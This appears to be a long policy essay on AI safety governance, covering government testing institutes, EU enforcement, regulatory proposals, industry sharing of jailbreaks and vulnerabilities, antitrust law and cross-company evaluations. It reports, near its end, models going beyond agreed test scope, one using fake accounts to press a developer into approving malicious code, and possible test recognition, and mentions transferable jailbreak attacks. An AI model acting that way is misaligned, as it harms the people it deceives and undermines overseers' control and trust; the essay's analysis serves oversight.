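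Government AI institutes could save developers and one another work by agreeing on how to test models for a given danger. If five governments each tested a model for the same danger in a different way, the developer would do much of the work five times, and the governments might disagree only because their methods differed.

### A warning from a simulated company

The best recent example of what an institute can contribute is a test on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where testers can attempt attacks without harming anyone. The UK institute built a range called Zero Energy to resemble a well-protected company and did not deliberately leave a way in. It consulted the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

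On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into the network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Only months earlier, in April, the institute had reported the first model to beat its simulation of a small, weakly defended company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

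For this test, the institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result therefore does not show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company. But GPT-5.6 Sol also ran without its safeguards, so safeguards were not the reason it failed where the newer models succeeded.

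Trist called this kind of work appreciation. OpenAI had already given both models its "Critical" rating for cyber risk, and a bank or hospital has more reason to believe such a rating when an outsider's test supports it. The National Cyber Security Centre then told organizations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). Even the institute had not expected such fast progress (Geo News, 2026, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*). A company without its own AI researchers would have had even less warning.

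The public warning came after OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it could help defenders prepare but not affect the decision to release. It also covered only one developer, though the institute expects to test others. Because two models now succeed every time on Zero Energy, the institute can no longer use it to distinguish models that are very capable at hacking from those that are even better. The institute will have to keep building harder ranges, which takes money and people.

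### What the European Commission can compel

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model, examining the source code if necessary, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can order a company to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. The Next Web's August 2026 article *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

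A company can avoid such penalties by leaving the European market, just as a member of a private body can avoid penalties by quitting, but a large developer would lose far more by leaving the market. A developer might still launch its best model late in Europe, or not at all. Some lawyers also argue that the Act's research exemption covers tests before release, a question that may come up if the Commission opens its reported investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

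The day after the Commission gained these powers, the White House said it had finished a testing framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework is voluntary and concerns the hacking abilities of advanced US models. The White House did not publish it or disclose what the tests would measure or when they would begin, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it was still secret in September. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce the key ones despite an agreement in September. There may be good reasons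 to hide the details of a hacking test, but it is harder to justify hiding which companies must do what, and when.

In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to make safety standards and independent testing mandatory, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026). A developer had published the most detailed public plan for something similar four months earlier.

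### OpenAI's plan for a stronger centre

In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that Congress make the American centre permanent and build it up in stages. The centre would get steady funding, faster hiring, a director who reports to a cabinet member, and classified computers for testing. Once the centre had enough expertise, the law would require developers to submit their most capable models to it before public release. The centre would examine what each model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains, then recommend changes.

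The centre could not block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would then have to publish the findings and its response to them. If the centre missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI also wants annual audits, a duty to report serious incidents, and a ban on federal use of models that nobody has properly evaluated. Organizations certified by the centre would periodically examine developers' internal use of AI, including progress towards AI that improves itself. This matters because tests before public release don't cover powerful models that a company keeps for its own research. The new federal law would replace state laws on the same risks.

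Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed the plan line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary that borrows OpenAI's title. She concludes that "mandatory" in the plan comes close to meaning "advisory". She thinks publicity and liability could work well enough for most risks but are weak for the worst ones, because a lawsuit after a catastrophe cannot undo it.

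Khan is most critical of the deadline. Suppose the centre has 30 days to evaluate a model and can finish two evaluations in that time. If five developers submit models in the same week, three can go ahead without a government evaluation. The rule is weakest when the most models arrive, and a developer worried about the result has a reason to submit when the centre is busy. She suggests giving the centre a limited extension when it misses a deadline, or increasing its funding as the number of models grows.

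OpenAI's design avoids putting a single government censor between a company and its customers, as Khan acknowledges. Its deadline also stops an understaffed office or a hostile administration from holding up a model indefinitely. A fixed-length extension would keep most of this protection, so Khan's suggestion seems better than OpenAI's automatic permission.

Khan also worries about who writes the tests. OpenAI wants the centre to work out measures of self-improving AI with developers, who would supply much of the data. Khan warns that a neutral law resting on benchmarks written by industry is "in effect, an industry regime". She would let companies contribute but have the public body publish its methods and keep the final say. Since there are only about five frontier developers, she asks why the government should certify private assessors when it could do the assessments itself.

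That would take money, and a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for the centre, ten times its present budget. Khan also fears that Congress might cancel the state laws before the centre is ready, leaving neither state rules nor a working federal system for a time.

Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic published one modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests. This would stop a dangerous model more reliably, but a mistaken or politically motivated refusal would also do more damage. A government with that power would need a much stronger testing office than the US has now, and courts able to review its decisions quickly.

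### How the institutes measure up to Trist's functions

No existing public body performs all three of the functions that Trist gave a referent organization. The ratings are judgements about late 2026.

| | Regulation | Appreciation | Mobilizing resources and connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Weak: can advise but not order | Strong, especially on hacking | Good: money, skilled staff and links to intelligence agencies |
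| US centre | Weak: voluntary standards, with some influence on federal purchasing | Limited by secrecy about American models | Good connections to developers, very little money |
| International network | None | Moderate: common methods | Links governments, but without China |
| European Commission | Strong within the EU | Moderate: can demand information, with less experience of testing | Can draw on outside experts and member states |

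The Commission does best on regulation, but it is a regulator rather than a referent organization, and it acts for the EU rather than for the domain. It could step in where a body that depends on consent fails. The UK institute is closer to Trist's idea because developers accept it and it does not try to do their work for them. But it can't settle a dispute between two developers or penalize one that breaks a common rule.

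### The case for relying on institutes

Elected governments are accountable for these institutes, at least indirectly, so the institutes have a better claim to act for the public than a company or a campaign group has. Keeping test results secret within government weakens that claim, because the public then has to trust results it cannot check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar point about AI's high-stakes outputs, arguing that people should not have to accept them on trust in institutions alone, without evidence they can verify.

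Governments also have information about weapons and foreign hackers that they cannot share with a private standards body. The National Cyber Security Centre's help with Zero Energy shows how a government institute can benefit from this knowledge. The US centre is less able to benefit so far, because its mandate covers only unclassified evaluations, and Khan points out that agencies do not yet have workable arrangements for giving it secret material.

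Unlike a competing developer, an institute does not gain customers when a model fails a test, so developers can show it things they would never show each other. The institute can also bring developers together. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) comes from a workshop in May that also covered the Frontier Model Forum's arrangements for sharing information.

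### Three objections and their replies

An institute that needs a developer's permission to test its models may become as cautious as the Refugee Legal Centre. The UK institute's embarrassing results for OpenAI's models suggest this has not happened yet, although OpenAI itself had already rated those models "Critical". A legal right of access like the Commission's would be the best remedy. Without one, an institute could at least publicly name the developers that refused a test or delivered a model late.

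Politics is currently a bigger problem in the US. One administration founded the American institute, and the next has renamed it twice, gone through two directors and restricted its reports. Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials close to the president might soften its findings to suit the industry. Others replied that being near the White House could bring the institute more attention and money. That is possible, but more money would not help the public much if the findings stayed secret. A law that gave the director a fixed term and required the institute to publish would address the critics' concern better. So would relying on institutes in several countries, because each government could silence only its own.

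National rivalry also limits what institutes can do together. The US centre has instructions to secure American "dominance" of international standards, so other countries have reason to suspect its proposals. But rivalry also gives each country a motive to examine the other's models closely. The US centre evaluated the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and it did not need their makers' permission because both are open-weight. Readers in China may discount its findings, but they can download the models and repeat the tests. For closed models, Chinese and American institutes could begin by agreeing on testing methods, which would not require either side to hand over a model.

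### Working beside an industry body

As of late 2026, a government institute would work better alongside an industry body than in place of one. Neither the British nor the American institute can set and enforce rules for developers, and the American one is too weak and too exposed to politics to lead the domain. The White House's plans leave room for both kinds of organization, since Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

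If the US centre approved an industry body's testing guidelines, as Thomas suggests, an office without a permanent director would now have a great deal of influence. It would be safer to start with the members' contract, in which each developer could promise to give at least two approved institutes a model a set number of weeks before release, including a version without safeguards, and to let them publish a summary of their findings. The institutes would gain a right of access they now lack, and the industry body would get tests that its members do not control. If the institutes ran out of time, the contract could require the developer to wait a further fixed period before releasing the model.

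## Sharing safety information between rivals within antitrust law

Outside testers usually have a few weeks with a model before its release, but the developer learns far more about how it fails after release, when millions of people use it and some try to break it. Its rivals could use much of this knowledge. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Andy Zou and colleagues (2023) built strings of text that defeated the safeguards of open models. The same strings often worked on closed models from other companies, though rarely on Anthropic's Claude.

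When a company passes on such a discovery, a competitor may learn something about its product, a regulator may punish the company for the fault, and a court may decide that the sharing broke antitrust law. A workable scheme therefore has to settle what members share, who receives it and in how much detail, what protects the sender, and what members never share. US airlines have been working on these questions for almost thirty years.

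### How airlines began to study crashes together

US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents between July 1994 and January 1997 that killed 841 people. In February 1997 a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 percent within ten years. That year the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, describes its first decade in AeroSafety World (2007).

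CAST brought together airlines, aircraft manufacturers, pilots' and air traffic controllers' unions, and several government agencies, with one chair from industry and one from government. Each member sent a senior official who could commit it to specific actions. Participation was voluntary, but the group expected every member to support whatever it agreed on. People could raise any issue in confidence, and nobody could pass on sensitive data without the owner's permission.

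The first study dealt with crashes in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. A team took ten accident reports, wrote out the sequence of events in each, and marked every point where someone had made a mistake or failed to act. It then proposed 106 measures to prevent these problems and scored how well each would work. A second team asked whether each measure was technically possible, affordable and practical, whether it could be in place in time without lengthy rulemaking, and whether the public would accept it. The best measures became projects, each with a deadline, an estimated cost and a responsible organization. CAST then did the same for landing accidents and loss of control in flight. By October 2007 it had drawn up 65 projects and finished 40.

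CAST's analysts estimated that the projects would eventually save more than $670 million a year, against a total cost to government and industry of $540 million. Accidents cost airlines an average of $90 per flight by their estimate, or about $1.05 billion a year, and they expected the plan to cut the average to $32.

### Protecting an airline that reports its mistakes

CAST's early studies relied mostly on official crash investigation reports. As crashes became rarer, it needed to find dangers in flights that had landed safely, and only the airlines had records of those flights. In 2007 the FAA started the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) system to pool those records.

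Airlines contribute flight data and reports from their staff. MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the government, operates the system, so neither a competitor nor an FAA enforcement officer holds the records. MITRE removes details that identify airlines and crews before it analyses the pooled data. An airline can compare its record with that of the whole industry, but not with a named rival's. A board of FAA and industry representatives decides what the analysts may study.

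Pooling is most useful for rare events. If a dangerous fault occurs once in 500,000 flights, an airline with 250,000 flights a year will see it about once every two years and may attribute it to bad luck. The cost figures above imply about 11.7 million flights a year across the industry, so the industry as a whole will see the fault about 23 times a year, which is enough to look for a common cause.

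The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes how ASIAS data showed that cockpit systems designed to warn pilots who fly too close to the ground were sometimes giving warnings when there was no danger. Pilots were learning to ignore them. Analysts worked out what triggered the false warnings, CAST adopted two measures to reduce them, and pilots then reported fewer false warnings.

People won't report their own mistakes if they expect a fine. In aviation, a committee from the airline, the union and the FAA reviews pilots' reports, and the FAA normally does not punish honest errors it learns about this way. It can still act against crimes and deliberate recklessness. In 2017, a crew reported that it had landed on a taxiway. The pilots explained that they had seen only the taxiway lights, because a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights. If they had kept quiet, another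 crew could have made the same mistake.

These protections attracted nearly the whole industry. The US road safety agency, NHTSA (2016), counted 45 airlines and 20 corporate operators in ASIAS. Two years later the FAA counted 46 airlines and 63 corporate operators, and the participants accounted for 99 percent of US airlines' commercial operations.

The FAA also keeps considerable power over airlines as their regulator. It expects them to consider the risks that CAST and ASIAS identify, and its inspectors can watch an airline more closely if it has not. AI developers have no equivalent supervisor in the US, so copying ASIAS alone would leave out an important part of the aviation system.

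### How much of the fall came from sharing

Matthews put the reduction in risk at 73 percent by late 2007, a little short of the 80 percent goal. The FAA later reported that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. The 73 percent figure comes from CAST's own model, in which analysts estimated how much each safety project would have reduced the risk of each past accident, then added up the effects of the projects already in place. This is a reasonable way to choose projects, but it assumes the projects work about as well as the analysts expected.

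The FAA credits the 83 percent fall to CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". Regulation helped. In 2000, for example, the FAA ordered airlines to install improved ground-warning systems, which address the type of crash CAST studied first.

Data sharing through ASIAS can also explain very little of the original fall, because ASIAS started near the end of the ten years. In that period CAST's members mainly shared analysis of known accidents and promises to act on it. GAO's *Aviation Safety*, an early outside review, supports this part of the account. Congress's auditors found that the FAA's related Safer Skies programme targeted problems behind more than three-quarters of fatal commercial accidents from 1988 to 1997. They expected the programme to reduce such accidents, but this was only a forecast.

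There is better evidence that ASIAS contributed to later improvements. By 2018, CAST had adopted more than 100 safety measures, and the latest 22 had come from ASIAS data. But data improve safety only if someone acts on them. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then found records of 15,214 occasions since October 2021 when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft near the airport had been within about a nautical mile of each other horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically.

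Information sharing probably accounts for a substantial part of the improvement in aviation safety, but nobody can say how much. An AI body that copied only the database would miss CAST's practice of turning each finding into a task for a particular organization, with a deadline, which may matter more.

### The Frontier Model Forum

AI's nearest equivalent to CAST is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. It aims to identify good safety practices, support research, and help companies, governments and others share information. Campus Technology (2023) reported that the founders also promised to cooperate with existing efforts such as the Partnership on AI. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the Forum still had six members in May 2026.

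According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), a member company must be able to develop frontier models or deploy them on a large scale, have a track record of safety, and intend to contribute. Requiring a safety record makes it easier for members to trust one another, but it could exclude the careless companies that most need warnings. Each member has one board seat, most of the directors work on policy, and nobody from outside the member companies is on the board. A board like this suits a trade association better than a body that may have to criticize its members.

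The Forum's revenue was $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. That is less than a third of the small US testing centre's budget, and it comes from an industry whose members spend billions.

The Forum also helps run the AI Safety Fund, which has $12 million for research from the Forum's four founders and several philanthropists. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Governments and academic researchers, as well as the companies, can use the test, so some of the Forum's work benefits people who have no part in running it.

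Most of the Frontier Model Forum's other output is guidance. Its *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports from October 2023 to July 2026. Those from 2026 cover the security of AI agents, tests in several languages, and whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. The Forum also testified to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity in June.

The Frontier Model Forum's most practical recent work is a method of rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards forbid. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes four scores: how much ability a jailbreak adds, how wide a range of tasks it unlocks, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. A short passage that lets any customer extract working attack code would rank far above a trick that takes an expert a week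 and yields little. With a common scale, a company that receives ten warnings from its rivals can tell which to deal with first. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

### An agreement outsiders cannot read

In March 2025 the member companies signed an agreement to share safety information. It covers three categories:

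- **Vulnerabilities** in models, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt training data.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to models or manipulate them, and information about who is behind them.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act on its own.

The Forum's issue brief of May 2026 adds that recipients may use what they learn only for listed purposes connected with safety or security, such as improving their safeguards, tests and monitoring or preparing for incidents. This should reassure a company that fears helping its competitors, but the limit will be hard to enforce. An engineer who learns why a rival's model misinterprets certain instructions cannot easily forget it when working on an ordinary product.

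The Frontier Model Forum reported in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers next. The update doesn't include figures on how many warnings members sent, how quickly they sent them, or how many led to a fix.

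The full agreement is not public either, so outsiders cannot tell whether a member must report a serious flaw, how long it can wait, or what happens if it misuses a rival's information. If one company found a dangerous jailbreak in March and told the others in June, outsiders could not tell whether it had broken the agreement. They also cannot check whether the antitrust safeguards are strict enough, or whether members can keep a warning from reaching governments.

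The jailbreaks should stay secret because a published list would help attackers, but the rules and some basic counts can be made public. The FAA publishes the number of ASIAS participants and the share of flights they cover without exposing any airline's mistakes. The Forum could similarly publish the agreement, with sensitive technical details removed, and a yearly count of warnings in each category.

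Members may also be most eager to share information when they have money at stake. A blog post titled *Frontier Model Forum* relays a Bloomberg report that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that copy their models through distillation. Copying can be a safety problem, because a copy may lack the original's safeguards, but it also threatens the developers' revenue. The report shows how easily a safety channel can begin to serve its members' commercial interests.

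### A shared database of terrorist content

Technology companies had already built a channel like this to counter terrorism online. In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of terrorist images and videos, and the next year they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism.

When a member finds a terrorist image or video, its software calculates a hash, a string of numbers that works as a fingerprint, and adds the hash and a label to the database, but not the material itself. Other members compare the hashes of their users' uploads with those in the database, and each decides under its own rules whether to remove a match. After a gunman broadcast his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook shared hashes for more than 800 visibly different versions of his video.

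Hashes let a small company benefit from the work of a large one without storing horrible material or seeing the large company's user data. AI developers could similarly share hashes of known malicious files or of the exact text of a jailbreak, but rewording a jailbreak would change its ordinary hash. To catch reworded versions, developers would need software that recognizes similar meanings, and it would make more mistakes than exact matching.

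Critics of the database object mainly that outsiders cannot inspect it. In *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), the legal scholar evelyn douek argued that such arrangements let a few companies decide what people can say online with little accountability. Human rights groups raised similar concerns with the organization that year. If one company wrongly labels news footage as propaganda, the mistake can spread to every member, and the person who posted the footage may never learn why it was removed. Syrian human rights investigators have lost video evidence to platforms' automated removals, but outsiders can't tell whether the shared database contributed.

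The organization has since published yearly counts and commissioned a human rights assessment. These help, but an outsider still can't use them to check whether a particular label is right. An independent reviewer with access to a random sample of entries could estimate the error rate without publishing the material, and the same arrangement would work for the Frontier Model Forum's warnings.

| | ASIAS | Frontier Model Forum | Counter-terrorism database |
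|---|---|---|---|
| What members share | Flight data and staff reports | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | Hashes of images, videos and other material |
| Who runs it | MITRE, for the FAA | The Forum, whose board consists of members | A non-profit that technology companies founded |
| Main protection for the sender | No names, and limits on punishment | Confidentiality and limits on use | Other members receive a hash, not the file |
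| What the public can see | Participation, coverage and selected findings | Categories and general results | Yearly counts by type |
| Regulator's role | Takes part and can act against airlines | None in the agreement so far | No power over the database |

### What antitrust law permits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, forbids agreements that restrain trade. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains how it might apply to AI safety. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

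If a developer finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, warning its rivals is unlikely to cause antitrust trouble, because the warning improves everyone's product without restraining anyone. The warning should leave out prices, customers' names and release dates, which could help rivals coordinate their business. Felstead notes that access to an unreleased model is harder to handle, since a rival may be able to work out commercial plans from the model itself.

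Agreeing on a common safety test also carries fairly low antitrust risk, and courts would normally apply the rule of reason. But some companies may design the test to exclude others. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a private fire-safety association's vote on whether to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipe had recruited 230 people to join and vote against the plastic, which lost by four votes. The Court refused to shield the steel-pipe makers from antitrust liability. A test that only three developers wrote, and that open-weight models could never pass, would risk a similar lawsuit.

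An agreement to delay a release is much riskier, since it restricts output. Felstead analyzes four versions of coordinated pausing that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed. A company that pauses entirely by its own choice has made no agreement, so it faces little antitrust risk. A contract in which rivals promise to pause together carries considerable risk. If each company instead signs separately with the same auditor, and promises to pause when the auditor finds a danger in anyone's model, the companies have a somewhat better argument for being judged under the rule of reason. If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

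Even under the rule of reason, courts may give safety arguments less weight than developers hope. A society of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) because the rule of reason does not let companies argue that competition itself is harmful. Developers defending a pause would therefore do better to show that it made their products more reliable or customers more willing to use them than to argue that racing is dangerous.

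A joint refusal to deal with a supplier can also be illegal. Five developers could each decide independently to stop buying from a data company with poor security, but if they agreed to stop together, they might destroy the company. A court would ask whether they had a legitimate reason and whether a milder step would have worked. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers jointly refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held the boycott unlawful even if the copying was wrongful too. That case is relevant to AI developers that want to act together against companies they accuse of distillation. They could more safely publish a common security standard and let each company decide whom to deal with.

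### Is antitrust the real obstacle?

Felstead believes that most safety cooperation would survive an antitrust challenge, but that uncertainty still discourages it. Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on what companies may do together. Companies that misjudge the law risk large damages, because private plaintiffs can sue and win three times their losses.

Developers may also be using fear of antitrust law as an excuse. Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement, and Felstead found no sign that a frontier developer had done so. He suggests they may worry about getting no clear answer, which is plausible, but the Forum has operated since 2023 with lawyers to keep it within the law. The developers' wish to protect commercial secrets probably explains at least as much of their reluctance to share, and a new antitrust exemption would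 not change that.

Some legal changes would still help. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts must judge many joint research projects by the rule of reason, and damages are limited to the actual loss if the companies notify the government. In the example above, the developers would owe $100 million instead of $300 million. The act probably covers joint tests, but it doesn't cover restrictions on output. Felstead would add a narrow exception for temporary pauses in response to a specific danger.

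He also supports an exemption for sharing information, modelled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law protects companies that exchange information on cyber threats, which probably includes some attacks on AI models. It is less likely to cover a discovery that a model gives good advice on growing viruses. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill, the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, that would cover such risks. Temporary protection would be a poor substitute for a permanent law because it can lapse, as the 2015 act did for six weeks in late 2025 before Congress briefly revived it.

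The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could issue new guidelines on cooperation between competitors without Congress. They withdrew their previous general guidelines in December 2024. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (March 2026), Felstead pointed out that Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, had voted against the withdrawal, so the agencies might be willing to write new ones. As of March 2026, all of these fixes were still proposals. New guidelines would not bind private plaintiffs, and a later administration could drop them. Political approval offers even less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that encouragement from federal officials did not excuse oil companies that had propped up prices. The White House accord, under which companies agreed to meet and set common standards, therefore does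 not exempt them from antitrust law.

An antitrust exemption for sharing warnings would be more useful and less dangerous than one for agreeing to pauses. But even cooperation on safety can harm the public. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had used an agreement to share pollution-control technology to avoid competing over it. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. An AI exemption should therefore cover only defined kinds of safety information, require companies to keep records that enforcers can inspect, and leave agreements to withhold safety improvements illegal.

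### The joint statement on cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

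Anthropic and OpenAI also promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both will move their own systems to newer cryptography, which relies on different mathematics, by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reported on the announcement the same day.

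Security researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw privately and give it time to fix it. That is harder when the flaw is in the underlying mathematics, because every bank, government and website that uses it has to change its systems. The two companies' public warning was useful to all these users even without the details. The companies said they worked closely with the government but did not mention the Frontier Model Forum or any exchange of findings with each other. Working through the government reduces the antitrust risk, but it may leave other developers uninformed.

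The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, in support of continuing such research. The day before, Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) had welcomed closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers. She wanted discoveries that threaten existing systems to be disclosed carefully, but objected to slowing the research. People trust cryptography because experts have spent decades trying to break it, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

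Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but the two companies' experience supports her argument. If both found weaknesses within a few months, developers elsewhere could probably do so too, and a pause by the Americans would give defenders less warning. Her argument is weaker for research that helps attackers much more than defenders, such as research on making a virus deadlier, because people cannot replace their bodies as they can replace an encryption system.

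The promised safeguards may also conflict with the open research she wants. University cryptographers keep cryptography strong by attacking encryption methods, but a model asked to help may not be able to tell them from criminals. The companies could give verified researchers wider access, under rules they agree on with cryptographers outside the industry.

Each developer could give a neutral operator like MITRE a confidential description of what it finds. The operator could then tell two companies that they had found the same weakness, without revealing either one's method. The companies could plan a single disclosure, and neither would delay its warning in the mistaken belief that nobody else was close to finding the weakness.

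## Running safety evaluations across competing companies

A neutral operator will find it harder to tell two companies whose model fails more often than to tell them they have found the same flaw, because the company with the worse score will probably dispute the test. The companies therefore need to accept the method before they see the scores. This applies to all three forms a shared evaluation can take: companies test one another's models, a common third party tests all of them, or several testers work separately under one protocol.

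### What to settle before the test

The companies first have to agree on exactly what they want to know. To find out whether a model can break into a network, testers usually switch off its safeguards. They need a different set-up to find out whether the model would break in unasked, or whether the public version would help a criminal who asked.

They also need to choose a scoring rule before the test, because whoever chooses it afterward can pick the winner. Suppose two models each face 100 factual questions. The first answers only 30 and gets 15 right, and the second answers all 100 and gets 50 right. The first makes far fewer errors, the second gives far more correct answers, and both are right half the time when they answer. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI (2025) found a similar pattern when it compared Anthropic's models with its own.

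Settings can change a score just as much. In another of OpenAI's tests, a model played a maths tutor who must not give away the answer. OpenAI's models could take instructions through a separate channel for app developers, which Claude lacked, so OpenAI left that channel out of the comparison. When OpenAI restored it, its o3 model scored above 0.98 out of 1 and GPT-4.1 rose above 0.75. Omitting the channel made the comparison fairer but less like what customers use, so a protocol could require both results.

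The test environment needs checking too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking tests, all built by the same outside partner, in which Claude got into real companies' systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the real internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, the instructions named systems that were off limits. OpenAI reports that the institute identified 19 cases of models going beyond the agreed scope, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. Someone other than the builder should therefore confirm that a test is sealed off, and the protocol should name a person who can stop it.

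Test questions have to stay secret, because a developer that trains on them will get a good score that means little. Secrecy is difficult when the model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can see the questions. The developer can promise not to keep them, and testers can write new ones for each round. Testers can also publish a hash of the questions beforehand, like the fingerprints that technology companies share for terrorist videos. When the testers release the questions, anyone can check them against the hash to confirm that the testers did not change them to suit the result.

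Even after agreeing on all this, companies will still dispute the grading. OpenAI tried about 20 variations of each of 60 forbidden requests and had software grade the replies. In one request, a landlord who despised babies, old people and disabled people wanted a professional way to hide it from tenants. The software passed Claude Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Claude Opus 4, which told the landlord to apply lawful criteria equally to everyone. After reading many replies by hand, OpenAI concluded that grading errors like this explained most of the apparent gap between Claude and OpenAI's own reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

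OpenAI deserves credit for a correction that helped a competitor, but a protocol should not rely on that sort of honesty. People who don't know which model wrote a reply could regrade a random sample, and each company could challenge individual grades before publication.

Other disputes are about what a result means. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a UK institute test in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the test. Regrading can't settle this, so the protocol should let both sides publish their explanations.

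Companies should also agree in advance to publish the results, whatever they are. If they can decide afterwards whether to publish, the public will mostly see the good results.

### When rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models, using the public interface. Each company relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. They published their results on 27 August.

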